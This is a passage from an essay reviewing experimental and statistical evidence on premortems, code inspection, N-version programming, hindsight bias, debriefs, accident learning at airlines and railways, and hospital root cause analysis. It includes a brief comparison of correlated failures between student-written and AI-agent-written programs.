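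The scenario came from a real project, so the judges could also check which teams had foreseen the serious problems that the original planners missed. The premortem teams did better here too. This is the best evidence for the technique, because the participants were professionals and the judges could compare part of their answers with what actually happened. However, the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, and all of them worked on a single problem that was chosen because it contained surprises.

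*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports a series of studies in which doing a premortem made people less overconfident but also tended to make them blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. An engineering team can plan for bad weather, but it would learn more by asking which of its own decisions had caused the failure.

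Teams may also identify a danger and leave the plan unchanged. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed 68 people in ten teams working on year-long projects. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. Excessive complexity was one of the main worries, yet few teams simplified their designs. The study had no comparison teams, so it can't show whether fewer would have simplified them without a premortem.

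Practitioners are more enthusiastic about premortems than the experimental evidence warrants. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run American nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site. It reports that the technique greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks, and lists the premortem as a best practice. The review was carried out by people already using the method and was not a controlled trial.

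Intelligence agencies teach the premortem and devil's advocacy alongside other "structured analytic techniques", set procedures for challenging one's own reasoning. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without this technique on a problem where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. These results are a good reason to test the premortem against known outcomes more often, since it too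 could look rigorous without improving judgements.

### Inspecting code

Software companies have run more realistic experiments, because they review large amounts of code and can count the defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published an influential account of a formal review method he called inspection. A few people study a piece of code in advance, then go through it together under a moderator, recording errors without trying to fix them. The method also requires the code's author to correct the errors afterwards and the moderator to check the corrections.

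Fagan compared inspected code with similar code that IBM programmers had reviewed in less formal walk-throughs. The inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing, and coding productivity was 23% higher. These effects are large and come from real work, but Fagan was evaluating a method he had developed himself, on a small number of projects. The figures also do not measure the benefit of review over no review, because both sets of code were reviewed.

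By the 1990s, hardly anyone doubted that inspections found defects. Porter, Siy and Votta complained in *A Review of Software Inspections* (1995) that researchers still knew little about the cost-effectiveness of different methods. A bigger review takes more people away from other work, and it can delay a project for weeks while the reviewers find a time to meet.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, studied professional developers who were writing a commercial compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 88 inspections, the researchers randomly varied whether one, two or four people reviewed each piece of code, and whether they did so in one session or two. In some of the two-session inspections, the code's author had to repair the defects found in the first session before the second began.

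Four reviewers did not find significantly more defects than two, and a second session did not significantly improve detection either. Some arrangements made inspections take much longer. In a follow-up analysis, Porter and colleagues found that the number of defects detected depended far more on the reviewers, the programmer and the piece of code than on how the inspection was organised.

The experiment showed no clear jump in the share of defects found when more reviewers took part. If each reviewer independently found 30% of the defects, for example, two would find 51% and four would find 76%. The reviewers may have overlooked the same defects, as in the beta-factor model of shared errors, or prepared less carefully because they knew others were checking too. The results also varied so much between inspections that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

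Few experiments on review have come this close to ordinary engineering, but this one covered only one team and one product, and code inspection is a narrow kind of review. The reviewers looked for mistakes in code that someone had already decided to write. A design review board also has to ask whether to build something at all, and four people with different specialities may be more useful than two for that.

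### Separate work, shared errors

The most direct test of whether people err independently involved writing programs rather than reviewing them. Some engineers had proposed N-version programming to make critical software safer. Separate teams would write versions of the same program, all the versions would run at once, and the system would use the majority answer. This protects against a fault only if most of the versions don't share it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether the versions fail independently.

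The participants were 27 students in advanced computer science classes, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with one another. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not screen out the same faults from all the programs. The researchers then ran each student's program on the same million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

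Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together far too often. To work out how many shared failures to expect, let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the failure rates of the individual programs. If the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

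The chance that exactly one fails, *P*₁, comes from the same rates, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Over a million inputs, this calculation predicts 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once.

For example, a program from Irvine failed on 97 of the million inputs, and a program from Virginia failed on 2,297. Both failed on the same input 94 times, although they would have been unlikely to do so even once if their failures were unrelated.

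Studying at different universities did little to stop students from making the same mistakes. Every shared fault the researchers had examined by publication involved programs from both universities. Some students had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways the points could be arranged. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. This suggests that people thinking separately can make mistakes in the same difficult places, even if nobody has misled them all.

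Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had acknowledged from the start that the study covered one small problem and that most of the programmers had less than a year's professional experience. The result meant that engineers should not calculate a system's reliability as if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions were useless. Shape of Code reports that later experiments also found shared faults, though the proportions varied.

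In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used the same specification and asked for a program from each of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the acceptance test on a million random inputs.

| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | AI coding agents (Ron and colleagues) |
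|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Shared failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs also shared many more failures than chance would explain, even across languages and suppliers. Ron and colleagues trace many of these shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. But Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults in their own experiment came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. If the cause is an ambiguous specification, the remedy is to fix it, and adding programmers or reviewers who rely on it will help little.

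Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues simulated majority voting among every possible set of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the sets had none. If the programs had failed independently, though, the average would have been below one. Similarly, an organisation that adds a second or third review team can reasonably expect some improvement, but much less than multiplying the teams' miss rates together would suggest.

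### Judging a decision after the outcome

Unlike people running a premortem or inspection, people writing a postmortem know how things turned out. Experiments show that this knowledge distorts their judgement in at least two ways.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had students read about little-known historical episodes, including the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each episode had four possible outcomes. Students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Others, who read the same description but were told that the British had won, gave it about 57%. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias persisted.

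A good explanation seems to make an event look more foreseeable in hindsight, which is a problem for postmortems. In one later experiment, German and Vietnamese participants read Wikipedia's article on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, either the version from before the 2011 disaster or the version from eight weeks after it, which described the causes. Those who read the later version saw the disaster as more foreseeable. The article may have been accurate, but an account that puts the relevant facts in order and leaves out everything else that was competing for attention at the time makes the outcome look obvious.

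Outcome bias is a tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients died from the operation. Participants rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient lived than when he died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions. When asked, participants said that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

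Outside the laboratory, an outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey told participants everything the decision-maker knew, but an investigator rarely has that much information. If one surgeon's patients die far more often than another's, it is reasonable to suspect the surgeon's judgement. A single death is much weaker evidence, and most postmortems deal with a single failure.

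Outcome bias also protects bad decisions that happen to turn out well. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) described a spacecraft project whose manager had made questionable choices. In different versions, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about the same for the lucky escape as for the success, and lower for the failure. The pattern held for students and for NASA employees and contractors. In related experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

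This is a small-scale version of what Vaughan found in NASA's records, where each flight that survived an anomaly made the next flight easier to approve. It also supports Google's practice of deciding in advance which events will trigger a postmortem, because people who decide afterwards will tend to investigate failures and treat near misses as successes.

The experiments suggest other changes to how organisations write postmortems. Investigators can build the timeline from messages and test results that people recorded before the failure, and describe what else those people were dealing with. They can show an engineer who doesn't know the outcome the evidence from a given day and ask what he or she would have done. They can also ask the same questions about some decisions that turned out well. The experiments described here did not test these steps in real investigations. Warning people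 about hindsight is unlikely to be enough, since Fischhoff's students could not disregard the outcome when he asked them to.

Hindsight bias is another reason, besides encouraging candour, to make reviews blameless. Even if people hid nothing, investigators who know the outcome would tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, and so would assign too much blame.

### What an hour among strangers leaves out

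In Nemeth's experiments, the dissenter always spoke up because the researchers had scripted the dissent. In a company, someone first has to decide that speaking is worth the risk. An engineer who challenges a manager's schedule will still work for that manager next month and may need a reference next year. The experiments therefore compare how listeners respond to sincere and assigned dissent, but not how often people in an organisation would voice each kind. If honest critics mostly stay silent, appointing one may be worthwhile even though colleagues take the role less seriously, because the assignment gives the critic an excuse to speak.

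The evidence for the premortem has the same gap. Klein argues mainly that it makes doubts safe to voice, since everyone has been told to explain a failure. But students assessing somebody else's lockdown plan have nothing to fear from voicing doubts. Gallop and Bischoff recruited professionals, which adds experience but not necessarily hierarchy. An experienced engineer in a research exercise can criticise a torpedo plan without offending the person who decides on his promotion.

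Career pressure could even reverse the hindsight bias found in the laboratory. Fischhoff's students had no stake in whether a war in 1814 had been predictable. The manager of a failed project has good reason to insist that nobody could have foreseen the failure, while a rival or a lawyer may argue that anyone could have. The view that prevails in the final report may depend more on who controls the draft than on hindsight bias.

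Short experiments also end before slow effects appear, so they can't show whether a red team grows timid after management has ignored it for three years, or whether a review board gets used to an anomaly. Porter and colleagues showed that a company can randomise its own review methods during a live project, among people who will go on working together. A large engineering organisation could likewise assign premortems at random to some of its projects and record which problems surfaced early and which plans changed as a result.

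## Debrief trials and accident statistics

A debrief, or after-action review, is a structured discussion held soon after a task about what was intended, what happened and why. The US Army has used debriefs for decades, and medicine and aviation have adopted them. They are easier to test than postmortems because a team can repeat a simulated emergency after a debrief while a researcher measures whether it does better. Researchers cannot experiment with real plane crashes, so they study whether whole organisations learn from failure by looking for patterns in accident records.

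### What the trials found

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. They counted a session as a debrief only if the participants took an active part, aimed to improve rather than to judge, discussed specific events, and drew on more than one source of information. This excluded performance appraisals and sessions in which a coach told someone how to improve. The original researchers measured performance through simulator scores, hospital records, and ratings by experts or by the participants themselves. Debriefs lasted 18 minutes on average.

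People and teams that held debriefs did better than those that did not, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement. If performance follows a bell curve, someone 0.67 standard deviations above the average does better than 75% of people, which is 25 percentage points above the midpoint. The other percentages in their tables fit the same calculation, so the 25% is a gain in rank rather than output. On a test with an average score of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, debriefs would raise the average to 76.7, an increase of less than 10%.

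Three samples had implausibly large effects, of 2.8 standard deviations or more. Without them the average falls to 0.54, which is still a substantial return on 18 minutes. Removing them also changes what the analysis suggests about how to run a debrief:

| | Samples | Effect, all samples | Effect, without the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debriefs, team performance measured | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
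| Team debriefs, individual performance measured | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli concluded from their meta-analysis that debriefs work best when both the discussion and the measurements focus on the team's collective performance. But most of that advantage came from two of the three extreme samples. Video recordings made little difference, and longer sessions did not produce noticeably larger effects. The apparent benefit of a facilitator rests on a comparison with only two samples. In *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education*, Boet, Bould and colleagues (2013) compared self-led and instructor-led debriefs directly by putting 40 operating-room teams through simulated crises. The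 self-led teams improved about as much as the instructor-led teams, although a trial this size could have missed a modest difference.

Later research also supports debriefs. Muñoz et al. (2022) report that Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis of 61 studies found an average effect of 0.79. They also cite a review of debriefs in critical care, in which 16 of 22 studies of technical performance supported the practice. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) is more cautious in its summary of the research, rating the overall quality of the evidence in the 2013 analysis as modest because it mixed randomised with non-randomised trials and the results varied widely.

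An engineering organisation can be fairly confident that debriefs help people get better at a task they will repeat, but a postmortem usually has a different purpose. After the Hubble investigation, nobody needed to practise setting that lens again, and the useful changes were to equipment, cross-checks and reporting lines. The debrief trials did not test whether a discussion leads to such changes. They also cannot show whether blameless reviews work better than punitive ones, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded punitive sessions.

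### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Like postmortems, debriefs often concentrate on failures. In one elite unit of the Israel Defense Forces, commanders routinely asked soldiers what had gone wrong in an exercise but seldom what had gone right. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested whether discussing both would work better.

Ellis and Davidi followed 98 soldiers on a navigation course. Each soldier memorised a route and then walked it alone for several hours, trying to reach about five points as quickly as possible without looking at a map. Afterwards a commander debriefed him for about 15 minutes. Commanders in one company went on asking only about failures, while those in the other also asked which decisions had led to success. The researchers wanted to include soldiers who had no debrief, or who reviewed only successes, but the army refused.

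Both companies improved over the following week, and the company that reviewed successes improved faster, although its debriefs took about as long. Interviews with 20 of the soldiers suggest why. At first they named more causes, and more connections between causes, when explaining a failure than when explaining a success, but this gap closed as the training went on. Ellis and Davidi argue that people rarely ask why something worked unless somebody prompts them, even though a successful exercise can contain errors or owe a lot to luck.

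Two weaknesses make this result less certain. The difference in the rate of improvement was borderline, with a *p*-value of about 0.055 in a conventional two-sided test on the published figures. Ellis and Davidi also had to assign whole companies to each kind of debrief. The soldiers were comparable because the army had allocated them to the companies at random, but each company had its own three commanders and the two companies trained a week apart. Better commanders or weather could have produced a difference of this size.

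Even so, asking about successes takes little effort and gives a team a chance to discover which of them were near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that people tend to judge near misses as plain successes.

### Do airlines learn from their accidents?

Researchers cannot assign accidents to organisations at random, so they check whether organisations that have failed more often, or in different ways, later fail less than others.

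Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They used federal records of accidents, which involve death, serious injury or substantial damage, and of incidents, less serious events that affect or could affect safety. They sorted the causes into 23 categories. They related each airline's rate of accidents and incidents in a given year to its record over the previous three years, allowing for its size, age and profitability, the severity of its past events, and the industry's overall experience.

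Airlines with more past events had slightly lower event rates afterwards. Each additional past event, with older events weighted less, was associated with 0.041 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 1% of the average rate of 4.07.

The variety of causes mattered more. Haunschild and Sullivan measured it as

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of an airline's recorded causes that fall into category *i*. If every event has the same cause, *H* is zero. If the causes are split equally among four categories, *H* is 1.39. An airline one standard deviation higher on this measure, taken across all its recent events, had 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or about two-fifths of the average. Once the researchers took variety into account, the effect of the number of past events was too small to distinguish from zero.

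They think that when accidents have varied causes, an airline has to look beyond the person who made the last mistake. An executive told them about a pilot at his airline who crashed after deciding to take off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew there forgot to replace covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The events seemed unrelated until the airline looked for a common factor and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had hurried because its culture put so much emphasis on leaving on time. After two de-icing accidents, the airline might only have made its de-icing rule stricter.

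The same pattern could arise without any learning. An airline with one serious, uncorrected weakness will keep having accidents with the same cause, so its accident rate will be high and the variety of causes low, while an airline without such a weakness will have only scattered mishaps. Haunschild and Sullivan obtained similar results when they compared each airline with itself over time. This controls for permanent differences between airlines, but a weakness that lasts five years and then disappears could still produce the pattern. Variety was also closely correlated with the number of past events, so their effects are hard to separate.

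A result from Haunschild and Sullivan's study of airlines should worry anyone who writes postmortems. If airlines were finding and fixing causes, an airline that had suffered many events with a given cause should later have had fewer with that cause. This happened for events with a single cause, but not for those in which several causes combined, which investigators find hardest to untangle.

Variety also helped mainly the airlines that flew one or a few types of aircraft. Large carriers with mixed fleets showed no such benefit. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry accumulated miles, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely or because they had departments to study other airlines' accidents.

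Railways learned from one another too. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate was far from the level it aspired to, it benefited less from its own experience and more from other railways' than when its rate was close to that level. This supports publishing postmortems, since a competitor may have the most to gain from reading them.

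### A method that finds learning in random numbers

By the 2010s, several statistical studies had concluded that organisations learn from failure. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) applied a standard method from this research to random numbers, and the results also indicated learning.

The method relates the outcome of each attempt to the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder simulated series of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier outcomes. In one series, the method estimated that each past failure cut the risk of another by 3.1 percentage points, which is impossible when the risk is only 1%. Over many such series, the estimates passed the usual test of statistical significance about half the time, instead of the expected 5%.

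The problem comes from counting successes and failures together. Between one failure and the next, the count of past failures stays the same while the count of past successes climbs, and the stretch always ends with a failure. So among attempts with the same number of past failures, the one that fails is always the one with the most past successes. With this method, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely, and past failures appear to offset this by making it less likely. Separately, running totals drift over time in a way that makes ordinary significance tests unreliable.

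Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died that day or the next, which happened in about 1% of cases. Under the standard method, transplant centres appeared to learn a great deal from these deaths. But when Bennett and Snyder assigned the deaths to patients at random and ran the method again, the apparent learning was twice as large.

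They proposed looking only at recent failures, and found almost no sign of learning when they did. After a patient died, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die. The risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher, although the estimate was imprecise. Earlier deaths among the previous ten operations generally made no difference.

Transplant centres may still learn from their failures. Operations at a centre were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them cover roughly three months, and lessons from a longer investigation would come too late to affect them. Consecutive deaths may also share a cause, such as a shortage of experienced staff, which would hide any learning.

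The criticism affects some studies more than others. Madsen and Desai's 2010 study of orbital launches found that the chance of success rose with the number of past failed launches. KC, Staats and Gino's 2013 study suggested that heart surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures. Bennett and Snyder list both studies as using running totals of successes and failures together, so the criticism applies directly to both. They also list the airline and railway studies as using similar methods. Haunschild and Sullivan's estimates are probably safer because they counted only three years of events, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend. Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse any of these studies, and they warn that the adjustments in each may have reduced the problem.

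The journal Strategy Science gave the paper its best-paper award in 2026. The awards committee went further than Bennett and Snyder, writing that unless researchers correct the flaw, qualitative studies of learning from failure are more informative than large statistical ones. The qualitative studies are more pessimistic. Amy Edmondson, whose work Bennett and Snyder quote, asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy and what share were treated as blameworthy. They usually answered 2% to 5% to the first question and 70% to 90% to the second. These figures are executives' impressions, but they are consistent with the argument that people hide failures because they expect blame.

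Research on individuals is also divided. A 2024 study summarised by Carnegie Mellon University tries to reconcile the findings by proposing that failure sets off some processes that help a person learn and others that prevent learning, and that the balance depends on the circumstances. If so, asking how an organisation can shift that balance is more useful than asking whether people learn from failure in general.

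### How long lessons last

An organisation can also forget what it has learned, as people leave and the accident stops coming up in meetings. Madsen and Desai estimated how fast this happens in the launch industry by letting the influence of past launches decay in their statistical model. According to the business magazine strategy+business, they concluded that organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, organisations would lose half of what they had learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they had learned from a success in under eight months.

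The percentages come from a model that estimates knowledge from how well past launches predict later ones, not from tests of what the launch engineers remembered. They therefore depend on the model being right, and it belongs to the family that Bennett and Snyder criticised. Giving older launches less weight may reduce the problem they identified, but it does not guarantee that 89% is accurate.

The airline data also suggest that lessons fade. Haunschild and Sullivan tried several ways of counting past events. Counting three years of events predicted accident rates better than counting only the previous year or going back to the start of the data. The best version gave full weight to events from the previous year, two-thirds to those from two years back, and one-third to those from three years back. An airline event therefore lost two-thirds of its weight over two years, while a launch failure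 would lose only about a fifth on the launch estimate. The industries differ, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat either figure as a general rate of forgetting.

Old accidents could also lose their influence because their lessons no longer apply, as when an airline retires the aircraft whose engine failed. These data cannot show whether an airline has forgotten a lesson it still needs or no longer needs the lesson.

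Several years after a serious failure, an organisation can go back to the postmortem, check whether each fix is still in place, and ask current staff why it is there. A redesigned part or an automatic test will probably last longer than an instruction to be careful, because it depends less on anyone's memory.

### Why fewer accidents may not mean better postmortems

An organisation that has a terrible year is likely to do better the next year anyway, because a terrible year usually involves bad luck that does not recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An organisation that investigates thoroughly after a terrible year and then has a much better one may therefore give the investigation too much credit.

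The effect can be large. If 100 identical airlines each average two accidents a year purely by chance, about 14 of them will have four or more in a typical year, and those 14 will average about 4.5. The next year, the same 14 will average two. If each had held a postmortem after its bad year, the postmortems would appear to have cut accidents by more than half. The 13 or 14 airlines that had no accidents in the first year would also average two in the next, and would appear to have become complacent.

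Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether regression to the mean could explain their finding that airlines had fewer repeat events with the same single cause. They argued that it should also have reduced repeats of complicated events, which did not happen. This is a reasonable defence of that finding, but it does not settle whether chance contributed to their other results.

Technology and regulation create a different difficulty, because they improve safety even at organisations that learn nothing from their own accidents. Between 1957–60 and 1981–86, Delta's accident rate fell from 10.9 to 1.6 per million departures, and TWA's fell from 19.4 to 1.6. Both airlines may have learned from their own accidents, but they also benefited from industry-wide progress. Researchers can allow for changes that affect every airline in the same year. But when a regulator inspects one airline more closely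 after a crash, the effect is harder to separate from that of the airline's own postmortem, because both happen at the same time.

Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours*, distinguish four ways in which an accident can lead to improvement. A railway can analyse its own accident, copy what another railway did after a similar one, adopt an outside agency's recommendations, or comply with new regulations based on patterns across many accidents. All four would lower the railway's accident rate, but only the first depends on its own postmortem, so a lower rate does not by itself show that the railway's postmortems work.

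There are also simpler explanations. A colleague's crash may frighten pilots into flying more cautiously for a while, or the airline may buy newer planes. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study included data on what had gone wrong at each airline, but not on how well the airline had investigated or whether it had completed the fixes.

Incident counts can also be misleading because many smaller incidents are recorded only if someone reports them, whereas a serious crash is difficult to conceal. An airline that stops punishing people for admitting mistakes may record more incidents while becoming safer. Haunschild and Sullivan reduced this problem by analysing accidents separately from incidents, and varied causes were still associated with lower accident rates.

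Bennett and Snyder suggest testing whether failures lead to more improvement in organisations that use a practice such as the postmortem, rather than whether failures lead to improvement in general. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation for a difference between sites that hold postmortems and sites that do not, because it should affect both groups if their earlier records were equally bad. The comparison would still be unfair if well-run sites were more likely to hold postmortems. A company could avoid that problem by introducing postmortems at its sites in random order and comparing serious failures at sites that had started with those at sites still waiting.

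## What incident reports in hospitals and software companies recommend

Accident statistics don't record what an organisation did between accidents. Incident reports provide some of this information, because most end with a list of recommended changes. Researchers have studied hundreds of these lists from hospitals, which must investigate serious harm to patients, but far fewer postmortems from software companies. The lists show what investigators recommended, but much less often show whether anyone made the changes or whether the changes worked.

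### How root cause analysis came to medicine

Root cause analysis is a family of methods that trace an incident to its underlying causes and recommend fixes. It was first used to study industrial accidents. According to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), since 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required it after "sentinel events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. In 1998 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, set up a national centre for patient safety. *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (2002) describes how the centre supplied training and tools, and how staff at each hospital investigated accidents and near misses.

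Investigators look for active errors, which people make while dealing with the patient, and latent errors, which are hidden problems that make active errors likely. PSNet gives the example of a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The hospital's investigators found 17 separate errors, rather than blaming only the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form. The cardiology department's scheduling system identified patients by name instead of record number. A junior neurosurgeon suspected the mistake but did not challenge the cardiologists, because the procedure had reached a delicate point.

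The VA ranked the actions that investigators can recommend by how likely they were to work and to last. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, adapted the ranking in its *Action Hierarchy Tool*. One strong action in the tool is to replace a hospital's revolving doors with powered sliding or swinging ones, so that fewer patients fall. It is strong because it works whether or not anyone remembers it. The weaker actions include training, warning labels, new policies and double checks, such as having a second person review a dosage calculation. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* say that training and policy changes are often necessary but unlikely to be enough on their own.

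The ranking grades types of action, not their results, so a good training session could prevent more harm than a badly designed machine. But the reasoning behind the ranking is sound, because a reminder has to work on every member of staff on every shift, including those who join later.

### What hospitals recommend

In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) studied all 302 analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State carried out from 2001 to 2008. A typical team had six to eight members, who met once or twice and interviewed the people involved. Teams proposed solutions in only 106 cases. Training was the most common, at 20% of solutions, followed by process changes (19.6%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2%).

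One team investigated how surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. It concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", attributed the event to human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. After a patient had a lung scan meant for someone with the same surname, another team reported that staff "were reminded of the correct procedure". Neither action changed the operating room or how the hospital identified patients.

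Kellogg and colleagues describe the most common solutions as weak. That description is fair for training and policy reinforcement, but a process change can be stronger, as the Joint Commission recognises in its guidelines. The paper's total number of solutions is 731 in the abstract but 499 in the main text. The lower number fits the reported average of 4.7 solutions per case.

Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, reviewed all 227 root cause analyses of sentinel events in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. Using the VA's criteria, an expert rated only 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In 72% of the investigations, the team made no strong recommendation.

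Hong Kong's public hospitals did worse. TapRooT, which sells its own root cause analysis method, summarises a study of 214 reports from 2016 to 2018 in *Research on Root Cause Analysis Effectiveness in a Healthcare Setting*. The study rated 2% of recommendations strong, 15% medium and 82% weak. Investigators had classed about half of the root causes as faults in the system rather than in staff behaviour, yet 61% of their recommendations concerned training and education. So investigators who find a latent error may still propose a fix that doesn't match it.

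Hospitals also leave many recommendations undone. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that they implement between 45% and 70%. Investigations in Victoria produced an average of five recommendations each, of which 0.4 were strong. If hospitals there completed 45% to 70% of the strong recommendations, they would carry out one strong action for every four to six investigations. They may complete fewer, because strong actions such as replacing equipment cost more than weak ones such as putting up a poster.

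Professional guidance now treats completing the recommended actions as part of the investigation. *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from ASHRM, an association of hospital risk managers, advises holding a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the investigation's final meeting, taking unfinished actions to someone who can remove the obstacle, and checking that staff have kept to the change for 12 to 18 months. The Joint Commission distinguishes a process measure, which confirms that the hospital made the change, from an outcome measure, which tests whether the change worked. It asks for at least one of these measures per action, so a hospital can comply without finding out whether patients are safer.

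### Whether the investigations prevent harm

Surgical teams at the New York hospital continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every case. Kellogg and colleagues suspect that weak solutions were the reason. But the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so a few such events would be likely even if the investigations had made them rarer. Without a comparison hospital, it is impossible to tell whether the investigations helped.

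*How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado et al., 2020) reviewed 21 studies published up to the end of 2018. Only two could show, to some extent, that root cause analysis had improved safety. Some of the other 19 analysed recommendations or interviewed staff rather than counting injuries, so this does not mean that the method failed in those studies. Ten of the 21 identified the recommendations as the method's main weakness. Kellogg and colleagues had noted in 2017 that nobody had run a trial of the method or of the solutions it produces.

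The most favourable evidence comes from the VA. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) found ten retrospective studies of changes that VA hospitals had made after an analysis, all of which reported improvement. PSNet also cites a 2013 study in which VA hospitals that performed fewer than four analyses had higher rates of adverse events than those that performed more. Both results could have other explanations. Hospitals tend to make changes after a bad period, so some of the improvement in the ten studies may be regression to the mean. Staff are also more likely to write up projects that went well. In the 2013 study, well-run hospitals may have both investigated more and harmed fewer patients.

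Managers' ratings are even more favourable. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on how hospital investigators arrive at their recommendations, cites a study in which local managers rated 277 completed actions. They judged that 84% had made things better or much better and that none had made things worse. These managers had to carry out the changes, so they had little reason to report that the effort was wasted.

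These findings are compatible. Shah and colleagues studied changes that hospitals had actually made, and such changes may well help. The studies from New York, Victoria and Hong Kong suggest that most investigations do not lead to a substantial change.

### Critics and defenders

Peerally and colleagues open with a case from a large hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye during a cataract operation. The investigators found that the surgeon had brought the correct lens into the room and an assistant had brought a wrong one. They blamed the extra lens and a failed double check. The hospital wrote a new protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for selecting the lens, trained its staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later another patient at the hospital received the wrong lens, this time one the surgeon had chosen.

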